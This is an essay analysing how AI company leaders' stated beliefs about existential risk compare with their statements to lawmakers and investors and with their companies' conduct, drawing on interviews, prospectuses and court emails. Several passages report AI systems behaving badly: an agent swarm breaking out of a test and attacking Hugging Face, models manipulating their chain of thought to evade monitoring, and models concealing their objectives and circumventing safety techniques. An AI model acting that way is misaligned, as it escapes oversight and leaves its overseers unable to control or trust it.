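# The gap between what technology leaders believe about AI risk and what they do

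## What is the gap, and how can it be measured?

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Their companies continue to build it and raise enormous sums to build it faster. Some critics conclude that the warnings are marketing. Some of the leaders reply that others would build the technology anyway, with less care. The argument depends on what the leaders actually believe, which no outsider can observe directly.

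Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, but he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, more than any company had ever raised in a first sale of stock, and for part of that day the market valued it at over $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters.

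A one-in-four chance of disaster and a record share sale do not logically contradict each other, though they seem at odds. Anthropic could spend the money on safety research, on training stronger models or, most likely, on both. Amodei gave his figure on a stage, and his private estimate could be 5% or 60%, so in this case we can only compare a public statement with an act.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A prospectus, or S-1, is the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and the company is legally liable for misstatements in it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026,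 *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Three gaps

Private belief means what a leader thinks the risk is. Outsiders have to infer it from messages, testimony, anonymous surveys or the reports of colleagues. A public statement is what a leader or company tells the press, lawmakers, customers or investors. Conduct is what they do with money, computing power, model releases, safety rules and lobbying. That makes three possible gaps, and people who argue about hypocrisy in AI tend to slide from one to another without noticing:

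1. Between private belief and public statement. The leader thinks one thing about the danger and says another, either hiding a worry or performing one.
2. Between public statement and conduct. The company does not act as its own words would lead a listener to expect.
3. Between private belief and conduct. The leader does not act as his or her own estimate of the danger would recommend.

Each of these gaps can occur alone. A leader's belief can match their speech, and their speech can match their conduct, without their belief matching their conduct, because "matches" here means something like "a reasonable person could combine these". If it meant "equals", any two matches would guarantee the third.

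A founder might privately put the risk from AI at 30%, tell reporters it is 5%, assign a fifth of her staff to safety and lobby for licensing. Her staffing and lobbying would be sensible at either number, so her only failing would be misleading reporters about what she believes.

Now take a chief executive who says "we need to slow down" and means it, but who also thinks that stopping alone would hand the lead to a more careless rival. He speaks sincerely and acts on his full view. His audience has heard only the short version and sees words and deeds clash. (Amodei used those words in September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He also said there that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. That alleges a gap between belief and statement across a whole industry, and it comes from an insider who also has competitors to discredit.)

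The last case is the hardest to detect. A chief scientist expects disaster, builds the technology anyway because the work is fascinating and well paid, and says in public only that the technology "carries risks". Her remark is vague enough to be consistent with both her belief and her work. A journalist who compared her speeches with her company's releases would therefore find nothing wrong, even though her conduct conflicts with her belief.

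Comparing a person's beliefs with their conduct also requires knowing what they want. In July 2025, after releasing his company's Grok 4 model, Elon Musk said that even if AI did not turn out well, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (quoted in Axios). Someone with that preference can think the danger is high and still build at full speed without being inconsistent.

What the person expects to happen if he or she abstains also matters. Amodei has argued that Anthropic's actions lower the probability of disaster more than they raise it. If he is right, he should consider the counterfactual risk, the risk that would exist if Anthropic did not take part, and a high p(doom) may be a reason for him to keep working. Groups complicate things further because most members may share a worry that each thinks the others lack (pluralistic ignorance), or each may leave it to someone else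 to act (diffusion of responsibility).

### Who counts as a technology leader

Leaders here are chief executives, founders, chief scientists and board members, because they can decide what a company does or at least vote on it. Founders count as leaders even if their job titles are modest. Chris Olah leads a research group at Anthropic, but he is also a co-founder, and a photograph in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows him with Amodei at the Nasdaq opening bell. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

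Staff count as witnesses because they know what leaders say in meetings but do not set the budget. Their own worries are also evidence about the climate in which leaders work. A person's role can change. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and he has shared responsibility for the company's conduct since then.

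### What a person means by "10%"

P(doom) began as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke, among programmers and bloggers who discussed AI risk online. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has never had an agreed definition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including terrorists with AI-designed weapons and autonomous systems that resist shutdown.

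Amodei's figures show the trouble this causes. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) of a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that this "will go wrong". In 2025 he gave the 25% for things going "really, really badly". A summary of the transcript of his Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published in June 2026, gives 10–25% for "civilizational collapse". These figures cannot show whether he grew more worried between 2023 and 2025, because the outcome changed along with the number.

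Reporters then add their own interpretations. Axios explained the 25% as an answer about AI destroying humanity. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reported the same remark under a headline about job losses and security risks, since much of the conversation had dealt with unemployment. Amodei's wording doesn't make clear which reading is right.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A colleague who also says "10%" but means any catastrophe at any time is much less worried than Hubinger, because that estimate covers more outcomes and a longer period.

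Christiano's guesses from 2023 show how much a person's p(doom) depends on which outcome is meant. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the invention of powerful AI, 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover, and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of that invention. He could honestly have given any of these four numbers as his p(doom).

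The time span can make an even larger difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk within ten years compounds to 41% over fifty years (1 − 0.9⁵), while a 10% risk within a century means only about 1% in the first ten years. Two people who both say "10%" can therefore differ by a factor of ten on the risk over the coming decade.

Then there is the condition. Many estimates assume that someone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Write S for that event, and assume for simplicity that there is no danger without it:

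P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom given S)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build superintelligence. Someone who says "10%, given superintelligence" then puts the overall risk at 5%, while someone who means 10% overall must think the risk is 20% if superintelligence is built. On joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. His forecast assumes both that superintelligence is built and that alignment is no more robust when it is, so it doesn't give an overall probability.

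A person may hold two numbers for the same question. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, said in 2024 that his own reasoning put the danger above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to allow for the views of people who disagree with him. Someone who heard the higher figure in private and the lower one in public would wrongly suspect him of hiding his real opinion. So if a leader tells colleagues 30% and a Senate committee 10%, the difference is evidence of a gap only if the outcome, time span, condition and kind of estimate were the same both times, which they usually are not.

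### How hard each kind of evidence is to fake

We can't observe leaders' beliefs directly, so any measure of the gap is only as good as the evidence of those beliefs. The ranking below orders sources from easiest to hardest to fake. It ranks them by honesty under pressure, but an honest source can still reveal little about the danger a leader perceives.

Interviews are the weakest evidence, because a leader faces no penalty for a false answer and may gain from sounding either calm or grave. The most common mistake in interpreting them is to forget the audience. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and Bloomberg published its interview with Amodei sixteen days later, so his audience included future shareholders. His figure could still be true, but a sincere and an insincere chief executive might have said much the same.

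Anonymous surveys remove the reward for lying but don't penalize it, and their results can be skewed by who answers and how the questions are worded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people in AI research and industry, with 111 replies from 1,090 people emailed. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship program. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Quoting only the first figure would make the group seem much more worried than quoting only the second. Surveys like this also reach researchers and students far more often than chief executives.

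A witness who lies in sworn testimony can be prosecuted for perjury. This threat works much better for facts, such as who attended a meeting or approved a release, than for opinions about the future, because prosecutors can hardly prove that someone did not believe a risk was 10%. Lawyers also prepare witnesses to answer narrowly, and readers often mistake a narrow answer for a full one. They may also take a leader's silence about danger as a lack of concern when the lawsuit was about ownership or contracts.

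Private messages rank higher as evidence of belief because their writers weren't trying to impress the public. But people also exaggerate in private to recruit a colleague, flatter a donor or win an argument. Selection is a bigger problem, since most of these messages surface in lawsuits, where each side's lawyers pick the passages that help their client. A striking line may be an exception among thousands that point the other way.

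Filings that carry legal liability are even harder to fake. For years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually little consequence, The State of AI pointed out, whereas officers and directors sign a prospectus and large banks underwrite it. Investors can sue over what a prospectus misstates or leaves out. They seldom sue over a warning that proved unnecessary, so companies list every hazard their lawyers can think of, and the length of the list is a poor guide to what they believe. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's, but also 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology few people consider an existential threat.

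Companies selling shares also have a motive to play down the danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did so "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. A filing is most useful where a company admits a specific and embarrassing fact, and much less useful as a record of what any one signatory believes.

Costly acts are the strongest kind of evidence on this list. Economists call an act a costly signal when someone without the belief would not make the sacrifice. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic cut off access to its models in China, at a cost of several hundred million dollars when that was a significant fraction of revenue. Such acts can have several motives, though people often read only one into them. In the same interview he said that a Chinese lead in AI would be bad for America and for democracy, and a person who holds that view might give up the revenue without any fear of extinction.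 The figure also comes from Amodei's own account in an interview, which is the weakest kind of evidence on this list. A better test would be a sacrifice that neither profit nor politics could explain, and whose size outsiders could check.

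## What do AI leaders tell the public, lawmakers and investors about the danger?

For about a decade, the heads of the largest AI companies have publicly disagreed about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX, have all said at some point that it could. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia have mostly dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google are somewhere in between, and tend to discuss it when an interviewer asks. We can't establish what any of them believes from their public statements, but we can compare what a leader says on a podcast with what he tells a Senate committee, and any differences show how he adjusted his message for the audience.

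### The 2023 statement and the numbers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and grades the companies on safety, also lists as signers Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah; OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo; and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. The list includes two co-founders of xAI, but not Musk, Pichai or anybody from Meta.

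The statement shows that the heads of three frontier labs were willing to use the word "extinction" about the technology they were building. People often cite it as a confession, which overstates it, because it contains no probability, date or proposal. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, since even a 1% chance of everybody dying deserves a good deal of government attention.

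Of the eight leaders, only Amodei and Musk are known for giving figures. Amodei explained his on a podcast in October 2023, in a passage that the journalist Garrison Lovely collected in his newsletter Obsolete. He put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. That range covered failures of the AI itself, misuse by people, organizations or states, conflict that AI provokes among them, and society's inability to cope. Three years later Nolan described the same range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a much narrower event. Amodei's range could also include a war that AI helped to start and that most people survived.

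He had described a different part of the same worry to lawmakers, warning Congress in July 2023 that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. That choice may simply have been sensible, since a committee can act on a specific weapon and a short deadline much more easily than on a range of probabilities for a civilizational catastrophe. Still, a senator who heard only the testimony would have come away with a quite different idea of what worried him than someone who heard only the podcast.

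Musk's figures are harder to interpret. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In September 2023 he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", which could mean one in a million or 90%. At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to the Future of Life Institute. That probability is more precise, but the outcome is vaguer, so it's unclear whether he had grown more worried. By November 2025 he was saying that in the long term AI would be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans", which sounds more like a forecast he had accepted than a warning.

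Hassabis has been the most consistent of the four. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy in Time, as something useful that could also be "terribly destructive", and elsewhere he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". He gave no figure for any of these risks. Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company, emphasized a different risk in Paris in February 2025, saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

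Pichai has been more candid at least once. In an April 2023 interview for the CBS News program *60 Minutes*, he said the downside was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". According to Obsolete, the program's voice-over immediately explained that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Taken literally, Pichai's words describe a more severe danger than that, though the program may have had grounds for its reading in parts of the conversation it didn't air.

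Asked on CBS in February 2023 about AI going wrong in a way that meant "lights out for humanity", Nadella said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that the solution was to make sure it never ran away. He wanted people to use powerful models first where humans were unquestionably in charge. That June he told WIRED he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a human across the board) "showing up, or showing up fast". He talked instead about the benefits, and recalled how late the industrial revolution had reached the places where he grew up. The two answers don't quite contradict each other, but a safety campaigner could quote the first and an investor the second.

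Zuckerberg and Huang have hardly changed their public positions. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical", and argued that people had built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards. In April 2024 he said that nothing the field would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He granted that worrying about bioweapons made sense, and said that the prospect of an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of a very strong AI kept him up at night. Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared a robot running the new software to a microwave oven. But in the same profile, he told an audience that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop".

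### Altman before the Senate

Altman's statements have changed the most. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June, according to Obsolete, he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that some "great companies" would emerge first. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

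Four months later he testified under oath in the Senate and urged senators to set up federal licensing and outside audits. Obsolete reports that when they asked him a similar question about the worst case, he did not mention extinction. Yet he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that same month. He is unlikely to have changed his mind twice within a few weeks, so the setting of the hearing probably explains the omission.

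He appeared before lawmakers again in May 2025 and said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A license is a form of government approval, so he appears to have argued against roughly what he had asked for two years earlier.

Altman can be partly defended on the grounds that he distinguished between present and future systems from the start. In a conversation that the software company Humanloop summarized in May 2023, he favored regulating future models but thought it a big mistake to regulate or ban existing ones. (Humanloop later took the summary down at OpenAI's request.) That November he said that "current models are fine" and needed no heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". On this account, he always wanted strict rules later, and in 2025 it was still too early for them. But two years is a long time in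 this field, and in 2025 he warned about approval itself, without giving a later date for it.

The two hearings are decent evidence that Altman changed what he wanted from government, but only weak evidence that he had become less afraid of AI. He could have thought AI was just as dangerous and decided that licensing was the wrong remedy, for instance because it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. His reference to American leadership suggests that kind of reasoning.

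### Do leaders soften as their companies grow?

Lovely argued that Altman changed what he said publicly about AI risk as OpenAI came closer to profit and he came closer to power. Some insiders say similar things about the labs in general. The record up to 2025 mostly supports Lovely. In late 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" and that the world was heading for its best days. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" named changes to employment as the only risk, and played down even those. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

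One of these softer remarks has a commercial explanation. At a New York Times business conference in December 2024, Altman said AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. As Obsolete points out, this gave OpenAI a strong incentive to declare AGI early, which is easier to do if AGI matters less.

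Amodei's tone softened too, but his estimate of the risk doesn't seem to have dropped. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". A month later, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined to give one, spoke about measuring risks as they came up, and said "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". He had given 10–25% before that interview, and the year after it he gave 25% for a somewhat similar outcome. Critics who track only his tone will miss this. Nobody can make the same comparison for Altman, because he gave no number to begin with.

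The pattern of leaders saying less about the danger as their companies grew broke in 2026, when the companies were larger than ever. Amodei began the year with an essay on what he called a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning of civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* gave more room to his view that disaster was plausible but not inevitable, and to his criticism of both "doomerism" and complacency. Later in the year Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws.

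OpenAI's warnings grew stronger before those of its chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2025, when Altman's latest major statement was still "impressive but manageable", the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that the whole field might need to slow down to study them.

The claim that leaders softened their warnings fits Altman from 2023 to 2025 and Amodei's tone, though not his figures, in 2024. It fails for both of them in 2026. It never applied to Zuckerberg or Huang, who had no warnings to soften. The evidence is thin, since it covers only a handful of men and writers picked the quotations partly because they suspected a trend. Recent events and the audience seem to predict a leader's language better than the size of his company does.

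### September 2026

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on OpenAI's website on September 6, went further than anything Altman had said in years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that he was concerned no one was prepared for the consequences.

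Pachocki's reasons were technical, and some concerned OpenAI's own tools. Developers grow modern AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimization step with enormous computing power, and they cannot fully describe the result. They train it to behave well in the situations they think of and have to hope the behavior carries over to others. OpenAI's main way of checking has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less effective because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even without writing any of it down.

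He concluded that no lab had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns, and wanted mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

In the same essay, Pachocki also justified carrying on. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because that is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but stressed that he did not think greatly accelerating the research was the right thing for the field to do collectively. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found this reasoning circular because the strongest argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter AI is the need to defend against other dangerous AI, though I don't think Pachocki was hiding this.

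He described the individual incentive and the collective interest a few lines apart, and wrote that "we all need to make a conscious choice".

On the same day, OpenAI published a second, unsigned post reporting that its researchers now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. In it, the company admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Pachocki's essay was probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab, but that the words still had to lead to action.

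Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then publicly accused the companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. On September 11 Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs, though some of them might not agree, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters and cited in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day he said publicly, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." For once, a leader's statements to his staff and to the public matched, though he may have expected the meeting to leak.

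The "Dario" he agreed with was Dario Amodei, who had published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that worse would follow if AI grew stronger without guardrails.

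Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this even if the others did not. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He set a limit on the second step because, he said, Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China.

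The essay also explains why he can now ask for a slowdown, after saying in 2024 that it was the last thing he wanted. He wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The newer models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. This is a coherent reason for changing his mind, but it differs somewhat from his 2024 argument against slowing down, when he spoke mostly of not disrupting the economic benefits.

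*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four rival labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz also noted that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

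The slowdown they endorsed is modest. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast". Altman said it would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't check that promise because they can't see how fast the company could otherwise have gone. The commitment to evaluators, which OpenAI has also made, is easier to verify because the evaluators' access can be confirmed by whether they have a badge and a company laptop. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on everyone acting together.

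OpenAI's requests to government also changed again. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. This departs sharply from the earlier "disastrous" remark, but stops short of the licensing Altman recommended in 2023.

The other camp did not change its position. Zuckerberg replied that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace by itself, and Huang said "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Nadella was closer to the worried group than he had been in 2023. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and said that AI not under human control was "not worth pursuing", but he objected to a handful of companies running the effort.

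In 2023 the leaders signed a one-sentence statement about extinction but did not ask for a slowdown. In September 2026 they did ask for one, and the harm Amodei described in most detail was a ruined internet. They may find it easier to act on a nearer, smaller danger, or to justify doing so to a skeptical White House.

In November, the month of Anthropic's share sale, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on choices, and that the right ones could make it "very small". He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

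"Very small" sounds far from 25%, but the two are compatible. Suppose the risk is 2% if people make the right choices and 50% if they don't. These numbers are invented, and p is the chance of the right choices:

0.02p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.25

This gives p ≈ 0.52, so on these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 25% overall and "very small" with good choices would think good choices only slightly more likely than not. Amodei gave the overall risk at a conference in 2025. In November 2026 he told readers about the risk with good choices, which prospective shareholders would surely find more reassuring.

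### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, people in finance wondered how anyone would write its risk section. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a columnist called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor".

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a sentence that appeared on October 26, 2026, in which Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic considered this particularly likely if people misused or weaponized such systems, or allowed them to act with a high degree of autonomy.

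Read strictly, this sentence commits Anthropic to very little. Anthropic says only that some people are concerned, and it qualifies their concern with "if" and "could". It is truthful but coy in writing "within our organization", since a reader of that sentence alone would not learn that one of those people is Amodei, who is named as chief executive on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

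Other passages are much blunter. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. It also disclosed, as Nolan reports, that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", it said. The models increasingly carry out Anthropic's research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

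Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can pay only as much as their capital and reinsurance allow, so any further loss would fall on victims, shareholders or governments. The warning amounts to an admission that the company could cause more damage than anyone could pay for. It must concern disasters that people survive, because extinction would leave no one to compensate.

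Nolan called all this "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view, pointing out that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree largely because they compare the prospectus with different things. Nolan compares it with other companies' prospectuses, and by that standard it is extraordinary. Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's other statements. His comparison is better for judging whether leaders change their message with the audience, because it keeps the speaker the same. He is right about extinction, since "concerns have been raised" is much weaker than Amodei's own 25%. But the prospectus is about as alarming as anything Amodei has published on weapons, failing safeguards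 and models that conceal their aims. Those passages describe existing products, where a misstatement would be easiest to prove in court.

Mowshowitz noticed another difference in what the two audiences are told. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that developers must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". By Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus makes it the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims there that it will lose to rivals without it. That is hard to reconcile with "if at all". He also reads the company as telling investors that it will accept embedded evaluators alone but will slow down only if the whole industry does, which agrees with the essay.

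### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, filed its prospectus on May 20, 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) has about 38 pages of risk factors (pages 26 to 63) covering rockets, satellites and AI together, compared with Anthropic's 94. The length of such a list is weak evidence of belief, as the comparison with a quantum computing company showed. SpaceX made a more informative disclosure on the cover, where it told investors that Musk would be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval. Anyone who bought the shares was relying on the judgment of a man whom the other shareholders could not outvote and who had recently put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%.

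Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, Berkowitz reported, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, OpenAI accepted a costly delay for the sake of safety, which is evidence that its leaders believe the danger is real. The delay also postponed when OpenAI's directors must describe the danger to investors in a document they can be sued over.

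| Leader | Audience | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Blog readers | February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Altman | US lawmakers | May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" |
| Altman | Followers on X | September 2026 | "we need to pace the frontier" |
| Amodei | Podcast listeners | October 2023 | 10–25% that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" |
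| Amodei's company | Investors | October 2026 | "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and outside it |
| Hassabis | Newspaper readers | October 2023 | Take AI's risks as seriously as climate change |
| Musk | US senators | September 2023 | A chance "above zero" that AI kills everyone |
| Musk | Summit in Saudi Arabia | 2024 | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" |
| Nadella | Magazine readers | June 2023 | "not at all worried about AGI showing up" |
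| Pichai | Summit in Paris | February 2025 | "The biggest risk could be missing out" |
| Zuckerberg | Interviewer | 2016 | Fear of a takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Huang | Press and public | September 2026 | "we don't need any new laws" |

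## What do court records, leaks and insiders show about leaders' private views?

Very few private remarks by AI leaders about the danger have become public, and most come from OpenAI. Elon Musk co-founded the company in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024 for betraying its nonprofit mission. The case, Musk v. Altman, made emails, text messages and a private journal public, and several founders testified in the spring of 2026. Staff are the other main source. In September 2026, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, and some of his former colleagues backed him up.

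### The founders' emails

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

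Three months before the email, Altman had publicly called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so the email doesn't reveal a hidden belief. It contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction. It does show how quickly he moved from whether anyone could stop AI, which he covered in two short sentences, to who should build it. Neither Altman in the email nor Musk in his reply asked whether a second serious project might make Google hurry.

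A month later Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also discussed a letter calling for regulation, which he wanted to release only once the new lab was under way, with a message saying roughly that "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needs. He was planning a public statement about safety around the launch of his own project. He might well have chosen that timing even if he sincerely wanted regulation, since the head of a lab gets more attention than a worried investor.

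In November 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk proposing bylaws under which any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" would need the board's consent before release. The proposal is some evidence that Altman was worried, since people rarely draft bylaws to impress the press. But he had strong reason to sound careful to Musk, whatever he believed, because Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before and was about to become OpenAI's largest donor.

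The clearest gap between private belief and public statement in these emails concerns openness. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted, told Musk he had seen interviews in which Musk and Altman praised open-source AI, and warned that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", so within a month of OpenAI's launch, two of its founders had privately agreed that it would probably have to become less open, partly for safety.

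Much of the fear in the emails is about a rival. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought two years before, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years, which is a forecast of a competitor's success rather than a p(doom).

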